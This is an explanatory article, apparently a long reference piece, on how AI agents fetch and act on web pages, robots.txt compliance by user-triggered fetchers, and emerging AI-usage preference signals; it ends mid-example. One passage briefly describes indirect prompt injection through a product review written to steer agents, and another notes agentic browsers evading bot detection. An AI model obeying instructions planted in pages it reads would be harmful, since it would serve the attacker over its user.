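# Consent, access and trust when AI agents browse the web

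## What happens when an agent visits a web page?

On the web, an AI agent is an AI system that fetches pages or acts on websites to carry out a task a person has given it. Some agents only read pages, as when a chatbot looks something up to answer a question. Others, called browser agents, click and type in a real browser to use a shop or fill in a booking form, sometimes inside the user's own accounts. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all run agents. The company that builds and runs an agent is called its operator.

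Websites have always dealt with people through software. Engineers call browsers "user agents" because a browser acts for the person using it, as Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) points out. (Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for more than a fifth of the web.) Over the years, browser makers and site owners reached a rough settlement in which the browser shows the page more or less as the publisher designed it, usually with the ads, and the reader gets some freedom over what to do with it. Agents disrupt this arrangement because a program can now take the content without showing the page to anyone, and then act on what it found.

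### From request to purchase

Suppose a parent tells an agent, "find me a cheaper stroller and buy it". The software running the agent sends this sentence to a language model, along with a list of actions the software can perform: run a search, open an address, click, type. The model responds with text that names an action, such as a search for strollers under a certain price. The software, which is the only part that accesses the web, runs the search and returns the results to the model. The model then names another action, such as opening a product page.

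To open the page, the agent sends a web request to the shop's server. The request names the page and includes a few lines about the sender. One is the user-agent string, the name a program gives itself, which anyone can copy. The request may also include a cookie, a string of characters that the site issued earlier and now uses to recognise a logged-in customer. The request also comes from a network address (an IP address), which is harder to fake because the server sends the page there, and a sender using a false address would not receive it. The server can also record details such as the time and a rough location, but the site owner has little other information about the visit. The request does not show whether a person is waiting for the page or a program is storing it in a database.

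The server returns the page, a challenge meant to tell people from programs, or a refusal. If the page arrives, the agent's software converts it into a form the model can process. Simple agents strip it down to text. Browser agents may pass along a screenshot, a structured list of the buttons, links and form fields, or a mix of these. The page's content goes into the model's input alongside the parent's instruction, and the model produces its next action from both. For example, the agent might go back to the results because a stroller costs too much, or add one to the cart because it is in stock and has decent reviews.

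The loop can run for a long time. Sandi Besen of IBM Research, quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?*, estimates that one query to a research agent triggers about 20 searches. Checkout differs from the earlier steps because the agent needs a delivery address, a way to pay and usually an account, and because a mistake costs money. Many agents stop here and ask the user to confirm. The software then submits the order form, the shop returns a confirmation page, and the model reads it like any other page and reports back.

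Agents mostly search for and compare products, and few of their visits reach checkout. According to HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), product and search pages took 80% of agent activity in August 2026, and checkout and payment took 2.1%. The firm, which sells tools for detecting and managing bots, draws its monthly figures from its customers' sites.

### Who contacts the site, and with whose login

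Which computer sends the request depends on how the agent is set up. Three arrangements are common, and the differences matter a good deal once someone objects to the visit.

| Arrangement | Who contacts the site | Whose login |
|---|---|---|
| Fetcher on the operator's servers | The operator's server, from the operator's address | Normally nobody's; the site returns its public page |
| Browser on the operator's servers | A browser at the operator's address | The user's, if the user signs in through the remote browser |
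| Browser on the user's computer, steered by a remote model | The user's own computer, from the user's address | The user's, already stored on that computer |

ChatGPT-User is a fetcher that runs on the operator's servers. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use it to visit a page when someone asks a question, and publishes its user-agent string and IP addresses. Such a fetcher can compare strollers for a parent, but it can't place an order on the parent's account without their login.

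Google runs browsers on its own servers under the name Google-Agent. It says they serve agents that navigate the web and perform actions at a user's request, and it again publishes the addresses. The desktop version's user-agent string looks like Chrome's on Linux with "Google-Agent" inserted. If the parent wants a remote browser like this to buy something from an existing account, the parent has to sign in through it, and the session cookie is then stored on a machine the operator controls. The shop sees a known customer connecting from a data centre. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the general difficulty that agents act for millions of people, but the server deals with an intermediary and the user behind it is hidden.

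Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome both run on the user's own computer. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026) describes Comet in detail. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, filed the brief with several allies in Amazon's computer-access lawsuit against Perplexity. It supports Perplexity, so this is an advocate's description, though the brief cites the court record throughout. According to the brief, only the browser communicates with Amazon, and the user's password is stored only on the user's device and never goes to Perplexity's servers. The assistant analyses the page the browser has already displayed. It may then send the user's instructions, information about the page and relevant browsing history to Perplexity's servers,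 where AI systems work out the next action.

Amazon alleges that parts of Comet take information from Amazon and pass at least some of it to Perplexity. This can be true even if Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, because they could still receive what Amazon sent to the customer. That could include past orders if the task leads to that page. The engineering alone doesn't determine whether the user or Perplexity "accessed" Amazon.

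This awkward arrangement also appears to be the most common among browser agents. In HUMAN Security's August count, Comet produced 40.7% of agent traffic and the Claude extension 22%. ChatGPT agent, which Lee's *The age of agents* lists among agents that use remote browsers, produced 19.8%. The count covers only agents that the firm recognises on its customers' sites, most of which are in retail, media and travel. The categories are also changing. On August 9, OpenAI retired its browser, Atlas, and moved the browser's agent features into the ChatGPT desktop app.

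A person can also start a visit and have an agent finish it. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe a shopper who browses an online store and then has an assistant check out. HUMAN Security suspects that many people sign in themselves and then let the agent take over. Its evidence is that agent activity on account pages rose from 6.4% to 7.1% in August, while agent activity on sign-in pages fell from 7% to 5.5%. This is suggestive, but it covers only one month.

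### Crawlers and user-triggered fetchers

A crawler collects many pages on its own schedule, for a search index or for training a model. A user-triggered fetcher loads a page when a person's request requires it. Operators often run both under separate names. OpenAI's GPTBot gathers material that may be used for training and its OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search results, while ChatGPT-User fetches pages in response to users' requests. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists a similar pair for Anthropic (ClaudeBot and Claude-User) and for Perplexity (PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User).

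Lee distinguishes crawlers from agents by whom they work for. A crawler does one repetitive job for its operator, while an agent does whatever its user has asked. Operators rely on this difference when they decide whether to follow robots.txt, the public file in which a site's owner asks named automated visitors to stay away from some or all pages.

The difference lies in why someone wanted the page, which a site owner can't observe. The server sends the same content in both cases. OpenAI states that ChatGPT-User does no automatic crawling, and the site owner has to trust that claim. Cloudflare similarly complains that when an agent fetches raw data without displaying the page, the owner cannot tell whether the content went into one private report or into training a model for a million users.

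In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker sort AI visitors by what they do with a page. "Search" visitors build an index, "Training" visitors collect data for a model, and "Agent" visitors carry out tasks for a person, usually in real time. Checkout on a user's behalf has its own category, "Transact". The scheme is sensible for someone writing access rules, but its "Agent" category covers both chat fetchers and models controlling Chrome, so it groups visitors that have no login with visitors that may be using the user's login.

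### How much web traffic is automated

Bots of all kinds made 35.5% of web requests to Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier. The figure covers requests for all types of content and comes from Cloudflare's public traffic data, as reported in TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026).

A much higher number circulates more widely. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reports Cloudflare's finding that bots generated 57.5% of webpage requests in June, along with a 53% estimate from the French security firm Thales. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) also puts automated traffic at more than half. That post announces tools that let site owners see, refuse and charge automated visitors, so Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the subject.

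The gap between 35.5% and 57.5% is probably because the two figures count different things. When a person opens a page, the browser requests the page's HTML (the file that holds its text and structure) and then dozens of images, scripts and fonts. Many bots request only the HTML, so their share is higher in a count of pages than in a count of all requests, where people are still well ahead.

People had already made less than half of HTML requests at times in 2025, so June 2026 was less of a turning point than headlines suggested. In its review of 2025, Cloudflare found that bots other than AI bots and Google's crawler made half of all requests for HTML at the start of that year, seven points more than people did. By early December, people's share was 47%.

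Most of this automated traffic does not come from agents acting on a user's request, as in the stroller example. Within AI crawling, TechnologyChecker's figures for the third quarter attribute 47.6% to training and only 3.7% to visits prompted by a user's question, though Cloudflare found that such visits grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. An agent in the user's own browser may not be counted as automated at all. Osmonbekov notes that agentic browsers that imitate human behaviour routinely get past the usual filters. The true share of visits in which an AI system does the browsing is unknown, and the published figures are more likely to understate it than overstate it.

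### What a signature proves, and what the padlock proves

A user-agent string is only a name the sender chooses, so both the sender and the website have reason to want something harder to fake. Most proposals use digital signatures. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the message with the private key to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. In practice, nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes.

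A valid signature shows that whoever holds the key signed exactly this content. It identifies the signer only if someone reliable has tied the key to a name, and it doesn't show whether the content is true.

Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, applies this to automated visitors, which sign their requests so that a site can check the sender's identity. OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business already sign requests from their platforms, according to Cloudflare. The shop learns that the request really came from, say, OpenAI's machines, but nothing about the parent who asked for a stroller.

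The padlock in a browser's address bar means that the connection between browser and server is encrypted with a protocol called TLS. TLS also relies on signatures. The server presents a certificate, signed by an authority that browsers trust, stating that the holder of a certain key controls a certain domain name. The parent can therefore take the padlock to mean that the page came from the domain in the address bar and that nobody read or altered it along the way. A fraudulent shop can get a padlock for its own domain about as easily as an honest one can. The padlock also covers everything on the page, including the shop's price and a stranger's review, but it is not evidence that the author of either can be trusted.

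Servers have to prove which domain they belong to, but visitors to a website are unauthenticated by default, and Cloudflare observes that no equivalent system holds them to account. Encryption also protects the page only while it travels between the shop and the browser. If the browser runs on the operator's servers, the operator can read whatever arrives. If it runs on the parent's computer, the encrypted connection ends there, but the assistant may then send page content to the operator over a separate connection.

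### Whose interests, and which question

The parent wants a cheap stroller and an account that stays private. The operator wants websites to stay open to its product. Site owners' interests vary. A shop owner may welcome a sale made through an agent, but a review site funded by advertising pays to serve its stroller comparison and gets no reader for the ads. The visit can also affect people who took no part in it, such as the customer who wrote a review, the small seller on a marketplace, or the relative whose address is in the order history. When an agent passes the page to a remote model, it sends their words and details too, without anyone having asked them.

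Disputes about agents often conflate consent, access and trust, which need separate answers. Whether the site consents to a visit depends on what its owner wants and has made known. The law determines whether the agent may enter, and it can allow a visit the owner dislikes or forbid one the user has approved. Whether the agent should believe or obey what it reads is a separate question that consent doesn't settle. A shop can welcome agents and hold a valid certificate, and one of its product pages can still contain a review written to steer any agent that reads it, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Believing a page is also different from obeying it. To buy the stroller, the agent has to rely on the page for the price, but it has no reason to follow instructions in a review.

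## Does robots.txt apply to an agent sent by a person?

Martijn Koster, a webmaster whose site was struggling under visits from crawlers, came up with robots.txt in 1994. It gave site owners a common way to ask automated visitors to stay out. Other webmasters contributed, search engines adopted it, and it remained an informal convention for almost three decades. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published an official version, *RFC 9309*, which kept the original method and added instructions for errors and caching. Koster wrote it with Illyes and two other Google employees.

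Koster had crawlers in mind, and operators now disagree about whether the convention also covers user-triggered fetchers.

### How a visitor finds its rules

A crawler first requests the file, which is always at the domain name followed by /robots.txt. The file is divided into groups, each of which names one or more programs and then lists the paths they may or may not fetch. The crawler looks for its own name, ignoring capitalization, and combines the groups if several include it. If no group names the crawler, it follows the group marked with an asterisk. If there is no such group, no rules apply to it.

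Within its group of rules, the crawler compares the address it is about to fetch with each listed path and follows the rule with the longest match. If an "allow" rule and a "disallow" rule match equally well, it follows the "allow" rule. It may fetch any address that matches no rule.

A group that names a crawler entirely replaces the asterisk group for that crawler. Suppose a shop uses the asterisk group to keep all crawlers out of its /account/ pages, and later adds a group for one search crawler with a single line allowing everything. That crawler may now fetch the /account/ pages.

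The standard also says what a crawler may do when its request for robots.txt fails. If the server answers with a code in the 400s, such as "not found" or "forbidden", the crawler may fetch anything. If the code is in the 500s, meaning that the server itself failed, the crawler must stay away from the whole site. So if an owner blocks a program from every page, including robots.txt, with a "forbidden" error, the program has no rules to follow under the standard. Anthropic similarly warns site owners that blocking its IP addresses may not guarantee an opt-out, because its bots then can't read the file.

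None of this physically stops anyone. Koster and colleagues write that the rules are "not a form of access authorization", and they speak of rules that crawlers "are requested to honor". The server doesn't check whether a visitor has read the file, and it will send a disallowed page to any program that requests it. The authors add that listing a path in the file makes its existence public, and they advise owners who want to control access to use a real security measure, such as a login. (Whether ignoring the file has legal consequences depends on other law, including contract and copyright.)

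The standard also leaves it unclear what counts as a crawler. Koster and colleagues define crawlers as "automated clients", such as search engine crawlers that follow links from page to page. In their example, a browser is a client that displays a web page. ChatGPT-User is automated and displays nothing, so on a literal reading it is a crawler. But the inconvenience they mention comes from crawlers visiting everything on a site, and a program that loads one page to answer one question doesn't do that. A browser agent fits the descriptions of both a crawler and a browser, since it is automated and operates a real browser.

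### One file and six programs

Suppose the publisher of a stroller review site wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results, but wants no part in training and no live fetching by ChatGPT. The publisher might write this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

The robots.txt file has a named group for each of OpenAI's three programs. It doesn't name any other company's programs and has no asterisk group, so no rules apply to them. The table includes three of those programs, with what each operator says its program does when a robots.txt file names it.

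| Program | Rule in this file | Operator's stated practice |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Fetch nothing | OpenAI takes the rule to mean that it should not train on the site's content |
| OAI-SearchBot | Fetch anything | The site can appear in ChatGPT's search answers |
| ChatGPT-User | Fetch nothing | The rule "may not apply" |
| Claude-User | None | Would obey a rule that named it |
| Perplexity-User | None | Would generally ignore such a rule |
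| Google-Agent | None | Would generally ignore such a rule |

The "Allow" line is redundant for now, because OAI-SearchBot could fetch everything without it. It would matter if the publisher added an asterisk group to keep other crawlers out.

The publisher can therefore appear in search and refuse training, but can't count on keeping ChatGPT-User out. If OAI-SearchBot indexes the stroller comparison and a parent asks ChatGPT about it, ChatGPT-User may load the page despite the rule. If the publisher responds by disallowing OAI-SearchBot too, OpenAI says it will leave the site out of ChatGPT's search answers, though the site can still appear as a navigational link. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* points out that such a site gives up visibility for a fetching rule that OpenAI may not follow.

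Blocking a particular agent through robots.txt also requires a user agent name to list in the file. According to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026), Amazon relied on its conditions of use to shut out Meta's Muse, partly because there was no user agent it could name in robots.txt.

### How the operators came to differ

Until late 2025, OpenAI told site owners in its documentation that they could manage all three of its programs through robots.txt. On December 9, 2025, it narrowed that statement to OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot, as the marketing news site PPC Land reported. It also explained that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates its actions. That wording, unchanged in July 2026, is weaker than PPC Land's conclusion that ChatGPT-User would ignore the file. It is arguably less useful to site owners than a flat refusal,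 because it doesn't indicate when a rule will apply.

Google has been more direct. According to PPC Land, it sorts its programs into classes: common crawlers such as Googlebot always respect robots.txt when they crawl automatically, some special-purpose crawlers respect it depending on agreements with sites, and user-triggered fetchers ignore it. Google's *Changelog* records that the company added Google-Agent to the user-triggered class on March 20, 2026. The entries up to late November don't reverse that decision. On November 17 Google published a guide for publishers who want to make sure that Google-Agent can access their sites, and on November 23 it moved an existing program, APIs-Google, into the same class, noting that the program's requests ignore robots.txt.

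Perplexity agrees with Google. It says that Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt because a person asked for the page, according to Search Engine Journal. But in an older help page, Perplexity says that its crawler, PerplexityBot, won't index the text of a site that disallows it, though the company may still index the domain, the headline and a brief factual summary.

Anthropic took the opposite position. In February 2026 it clarified that all three of its named bots (ClaudeBot, Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot) respect robots.txt, and it still said so in November. Anthropic tells site owners that disallowing Claude-User stops its system from retrieving their content in response to users' queries, and warns that this may make their sites less visible. The promise doesn't cover the Claude extension for Chrome, and Anthropic deals separately with Claude-Agent, the name for the browsers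 it hosts.

Fox (2026) finds in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* that most user-triggered fetchers ignore robots.txt. She advises site owners who want to stop these fetchers to block their requests at the server or through their network provider.

### Is a fetcher more like a browser or a crawler?

The argument for the exemption compares agents to browsers. Chrome has never checked robots.txt before showing someone a page, and it isn't expected to. If the parent may open the stroller comparison in Chrome, it seems arbitrary to stop a program from opening the same page on the parent's instruction. Hall makes the browser comparison in a guide to Perplexity-User, and Google relies on the same idea when it says that its fetchers generally ignore the rules because a user requested the fetch. Dark Visitors, which sells tools for tracking bots, concludes that a site blocking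 AI assistants is in effect blocking the people who use them.

Site owners often respond by pointing to the amount of fetching. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which draws on more than 5,000 websites, attributes 3.3% of bot visits to ChatGPT-User, slightly more than to ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler. According to HUMAN Security figures reported by Fortune (2026), traffic from agents that click and fill in forms rose 7,851% in a year, compared with 597% for scrapers, although training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

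High volume alone doesn't invalidate the comparison between agents and browsers. Ten thousand fetches for ten thousand people probably burden a server less than ten thousand people using browsers, because a simple fetcher downloads the text and skips the images, scripts and fonts. A site operator concerned about load might even prefer the fetcher.

Concerns about advertising are harder to answer, because nobody sees the ads when, as PPC Land puts it, the agent visits the page and the user doesn't. TollBit, a company that monitors bots and licenses content, counted one human visit referred by an AI app for every 179 AI bot visits to European publishers in the first half of 2026, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. The number of bot visits per referred human visit rose from 150 in the first quarter to 227 in the second. These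 figures cover AI bots of every kind, so they are weak evidence about page fetchers in particular, but the trend is bad for anyone who depends on visits.

Defenders of the exemption can point out that robots.txt never applied to browsers with ad blockers. But a reader with an ad blocker still visits the site, sees whose work it is and might subscribe, whereas a chatbot's user may never get there. Browser agents create the opposite problem because they often load the ads. The publisher can then count a view of an ad that no person saw, which costs the advertiser money and makes the publisher's audience figures less reliable.

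The browser comparison looks weakest when one request leads to many page loads. Google's list of user-triggered fetchers includes one for NotebookLM, a research tool, which requests individual addresses that users have supplied as sources. It also includes Google-Agent, which navigates the web to carry out a task and so often has to pick the pages itself. Google exempts both from robots.txt for the same reason, that a user requested the fetch. That is literally true for NotebookLM, but Google-Agent's user requested a result and may never learn which sites the agent opened to get it. Sandi Besen estimates that one research query takes about 20 searches. A program that follows links and chooses which to open next is doing on a small scale what Koster and colleagues describe crawlers doing.

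Stored copies make it even harder to distinguish fetching a page for a person from crawling it. In tests by TollBit (2025), ChatGPT kept a fetched page for 30 minutes and Gemini for 15, while Claude kept one for more than 16 days. Caching spares the site repeated requests. But if an operator uses the stored copy to answer someone else's question, the second person's question triggers no fetch, and the copy works rather like an entry in a search index.

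The case for the exemption is therefore persuasive when the user named the page and much weaker when the agent found it. A site owner can't tell these requests apart because both carry the same name, and robots.txt can't distinguish them either. Anthropic's policy shows that an operator can follow the file for all such requests, though this means Claude will sometimes refuse to open a page that its user could open in another tab.

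Fetchers could take a middle course by obeying rules that name them and disregarding the asterisk. Many owners wrote their asterisk rules with crawlers in mind, and some wrote them before AI assistants existed. The difference would be large. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) finds that 12.7% of sites disallow AI crawlers by name, while another 27.2% disallow them only through a rule against all bots. (Zyte sells scraping tools, so it has reason to stress that the larger group didn't single out AI.) An owner who blocks "ChatGPT-User" by name has plainly thought about the question, and it's hard to see how the comparison with browsers justifies always overruling that owner. None of the four operators describes its policy this way.

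### How often fetchers reach disallowed pages

The most widely reported measurements come from TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026), which covers the first half of the year. Search Engine Journal reports that, on European sites, about 15% of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified reached disallowed addresses. It's unclear from this wording whether 15% is a share of programs or of requests. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had explicitly listed them, and ChatGPT-User did so on the most sites.

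Site owners' rules vary by region. In Europe, 9% of sites disallow Claude-User and 13% disallow Perplexity-User, while in North America 26% disallow each. For most of the newest fetchers, the European rate is below 10%. More sites disallow ChatGPT-User than any other fetcher of its kind.

TollBit counts any request to a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator has said about its policy. The total is a reasonable measure of whether site owners get what they ask for, but a poor measure of which operators break promises. OpenAI has warned that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, and Anthropic has said that Claude-User follows them, yet a disallowed fetch by either agent counts the same. If TollBit identifies fetchers by the user-agent string alone, the total will also include requests from impostors using OpenAI's name.

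PPC Land points out that the method also makes a fetcher look well behaved if few publishers name it in robots.txt, because it has few rules to break. Two fetchers could behave identically, visiting all 456 European publishers in TollBit's sample and ignoring every rule. If 40% of the publishers disallowed the first and 9% disallowed the second, TollBit would record violations on 182 sites for the first and 41 for the second.

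The "nearly half" figures avoid most of this distortion because they cover only sites that named the fetcher. They still don't show that ChatGPT-User respected the rules on the other half, because users' questions may never have led it to a disallowed page there. The European samples for the newest fetchers are also small, since 9% of 456 publishers is about 41.

TollBit has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a paywall for bots and agents as well as licensed access to publishers' content, and both are easier to sell if robots.txt doesn't work. Its sample of 3,906 publishers may also be unrepresentative. Digiday reports that TollBit found bots ignored the rules of the median European site nearly three times as often as those of North American sites. A researcher at the news publishers' association INMA told Digiday that TollBit's customer mix could be one reason for this gap.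 Cloudflare and the security firm DataDome didn't see the same gap in their own data, though they looked at how much bots visit, not whether they follow the rules.

TollBit's successive reports don't show a reliable trend either. Across all AI bots, it found that 3.3% of requests bypassed robots.txt at the end of 2024 and 13.26% did in the second quarter of 2025. Another TollBit report, covered in TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, put the average bypass rate at around 30% and the rate for ChatGPT-User at up to 42%. The 15% figure for 2026 is for page fetchers on European sites, so it doesn't show that compliance has improved.

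Known Agents reports much higher compliance, with bots following robots.txt rules 98.5% of the time. It has the opposite interest, since one of its products is an automatically updated robots.txt. The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to, because Known Agents averages over bots of every type, and a site owner can learn very little about fetchers from that average. Search engine and SEO crawlers make up more than 40% of the bot visits it records, while AI assistants such as ChatGPT-User account for 3.8%. If the average is weighted by visits, it could still be 96% even if every visit by those assistants broke a rule.

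Counts of robots.txt compliance, like traffic counts, mostly miss agents in the user's own browser because products like Comet show up in a site's logs as ordinary Chrome, a limit TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) acknowledges. A site owner can't write a rule for a visitor that looks like Chrome, so TollBit has no bypass to record. Specialist detection doesn't necessarily help. In a case study for *FP-Agent* (2026), Cloudflare's bot detection recognised one of seven browser agents.

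## Can a site say how its pages may be used?

To block a specific bot in robots.txt, a publisher has to know its name. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by a standards body for the news industry, finds that 41.3% of the sites it checked disallow Common Crawl's bot and 38.5% disallow ByteDance's. IPTC asks readers to send in any bots missing from its list. Even a publisher who copied the full list would have no rule for agents launched later.

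A crawler's name is also a poor guide to how a page will be used. Google can fetch a page once for its search index, then use the same copy to train its Gemini models or to "ground" an answer, which means giving a model the page's text while it writes. Google partly addresses this with "Google-Extended", a name that sites can list in robots.txt although no crawler uses it. According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), disallowing this name tells Google not to use the pages it crawls for training Gemini or for grounding answers in the Gemini app and Vertex AI, Google's service for developers. The site stays in Google Search. But if every company creates its own name like this, publishers will again have to keep a list of names.

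Preference signals are meant to solve this by letting site owners specify uses. An owner can state once that nobody should train AI models on the site, and the statement covers companies the owner has never heard of.

### Two uses, and three possible answers

The IETF set up the AI Preferences working group in January 2025 to write a common vocabulary of uses. The group was supposed to finish by that September but is still working. Its draft of August 19, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines two uses, training and search.

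Training means using a page to adjust the parameters (the internal numbers) of a model that produces text, images or other content. That includes fine-tuning a chatbot but not teaching a spam filter to recognise spam. Search means using the page in an application whose main purpose is to pick out items and send people to them. Each result must link to the original, and any excerpt must help the user judge whether the result is relevant. Translating an excerpt counts as search, but summaries don't. Training a ranking model on the page also counts as search if only the search application uses the model.

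An owner can allow or disallow each use, or leave it out. If the owner leaves it out, the preference is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a company should then assume. A company could treat an unknown preference as either refusal or permission and still comply with the draft.

Statements can also conflict. A photo on a stroller review site might carry the photographer's refusal of training in its metadata, while the site's own file allows training. The refusal applies unless the parties have another way to settle the conflict. A contract can override either statement, so a publisher that sells a training licence to one company doesn't have to rewrite its public file. The syntax is strict enough that if an owner types a capital letter in a label, software can't parse the statement and every preference in it becomes unknown.

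A companion draft, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), gives two main methods for attaching these statements to content. The server can send a "Content-Usage" line with the page, or the owner can put the same line in robots.txt. In a later version (IETF, 2025), the robots.txt line can begin with a path, so that it applies to only part of a site. For agents, the line sent with the page is probably more useful. A fetcher whose operator exempts it from robots.txt may never request that file, but it still receives whatever the server sends with the page.

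The working group keeps these statements separate from rules about fetching, as it confirmed in April 2026. This separation makes breaches harder to detect. A site owner can check the server's logs for a crawler that fetched a disallowed page, but those logs don't show what a company did with a page it was allowed to fetch.

### Why there is no category for answering a question

The August draft has categories only for training and search, so the owner of the stroller comparison can't state a preference about a chatbot loading the page and writing a paragraph from it, which is what this kind of agent is built to do. The chatbot isn't training on the page, and because it summarises, it isn't search either.

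In July 2025 the IETF group's draft listed an "AI Use" category. When the group asked for final comments that September, several participants objected to the whole approach. According to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), they pointed out that AI is a technique, not a purpose, so refusing "AI" is a bit like refusing the Python programming language. Search engines use AI at nearly every stage, and a publisher who refused it might disappear from search by accident. The group then tried "AI Output", which covered anything an AI system generates from a page and presents to its user. Search was a narrower version of the same category, limited to links and verbatim excerpts. By August 2026 the group had removed "AI Output" too.

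The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record arguments for and against a category for AI answers. Supporters said that fetching for AI answers is replacing search traffic and taking visitors away from small publishers. They also worried that a chatbot could harm a publisher's reputation by garbling a recipe or an itinerary and attributing it to the site. One opponent replied that controlling what people do with information after publication goes against the basic bargain of the open web. As a compromise, another participant suggested that publishers could allow AI answers on condition that the answers carry attribution and a link.

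The publishers' complaint has merit because an answer can replace a visit to the page, while training usually doesn't. But a rule against using a page as input is hard to limit to that case, and could also cover a reader who asks an assistant to explain an article already open on the screen. The April participants tried to separate automatic retrieval from documents that users supply themselves, but couldn't settle how to treat a user who pastes in a web address. The compromise also works better for chatbots than for shopping agents, because an agent that reads six reviews and then buys a stroller may not display anything it could attach a link to.

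On search, some participants feared that a ban on "generative" features would cover harmless ones such as automatic image cropping. Others feared that search companies would train general models on publishers' pages and call it search. The group voted 75% to 25% to drop the requirement that excerpts be verbatim, mainly to allow translation and text-to-speech.

Keller and Thomson label the sections that define these terms as lacking consensus, but the group has since moved closer to agreement. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) reported on November 4 that both definitions had changed again after a meeting in late August, and that participants had mostly agreed on search for now and were still discussing only some wording on training. The category for answers remained contentious.

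### Content Signals and Really Simple Licensing

Two outside schemes cover the use of pages in AI answers. Cloudflare introduced Content Signals in September 2025, as a line in robots.txt with three labels: "search", "ai-train" and "ai-input". The third covers giving a page to a model while it writes an answer. Each label takes a yes or a no, and leaving one out expresses no preference. When Cloudflare began adding the line to the robots.txt files it manages for customers, it allowed search, refused training and left out "ai-input", so most of those sites had no stated preference on agents. A similar proposal, *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), reached the IETF that October.

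Cloudflare also divides "use" into three levels called immediate, reference and full. Going by the names, the levels depend on how much of a page a company keeps and for how long, rather than on which product it goes into. That would suit agents better than the IETF's categories, because an owner could accept an agent that reads a page for one task but refuse one that stores it.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of publishers and technology companies launched in the same month as Content Signals, lets a site set terms for use as well as allow or refuse it. A line in robots.txt points to a licence file, which lists the permitted uses and the terms for each. A use might be free, require attribution, or carry a fee per crawl or a fee each time a model draws on the content. According to the IETF minutes, one participant said the "AI input" categories in RSL and Content Signals were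 designed to be compatible with the IETF's work. RSL is harder for an agent to comply with than the other signals. An agent with a parent waiting for an answer can't negotiate for weeks, as a company planning a training run can, so it needs authority to accept a price on the spot or has to go elsewhere.

### Four companies back a training opt-out

On October 30, 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic proposed a simpler method in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would support it. The site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group but puts "__usage_ai-training" where a crawler's name would go. "Disallow" in that group means "don't train on this", whichever company's crawler collected the page.

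Existing software can already read Kelley's robots.txt group, unlike a new "Content-Usage" line. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, notes that the group uses only familiar lines, whereas Google's robots.txt reader would discard "Content-Usage" as a line it doesn't recognise. Sasson also warns that a group marked with an asterisk never matches the new name, so the owner of a site that has disallowed every robot for years still has to add Kelley's group to state this preference.

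None of the companies honoured the signal when they announced it. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will start on February 1, 2027. OpenAI promised support "in the coming months", and Anthropic had begun building it but gave no date. On October 30, Google added a note to its crawler documentation saying that it intends to support the signal, and Rijo quotes the note as giving a target of early 2027. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper argues that this may not matter if the largest search and AI companies all use it.

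Google will also treat the training opt-out as a block on Google-Extended unless the site mentions Google-Extended separately, according to a company blog post by John Mueller quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026). Because Google-Extended covers grounding as well as training, a publisher who refuses training everywhere also drops out of grounded answers in the Gemini app. To stay in those answers, the publisher has to allow Google-Extended, which also permits Gemini training. Google's bundling is a choice rather than a technical necessity, since Microsoft lets sites decide on training and grounding separately and stay in Bing's results either way, according to *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026).

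### One statement, line by line

Suppose the stroller review site wants to appear in search results but wants no part in training or AI answers. Its owner combines the three formats:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

A chatbot's fetcher arrives because someone has asked which stroller folds smallest.

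The first two lines let any program load any page. If an operator exempts its fetcher from robots.txt, the fetcher may never read any of the file.

"Content-Usage" is the IETF's line. It refuses training, which the fetcher isn't doing, and allows search, which doesn't include writing a summary. The owner's preference about the answer is therefore unknown. (The spelling matters here as well. Had the owner written "search=yes" in this line, as in Cloudflare's format, the preference about search would be unknown too.)

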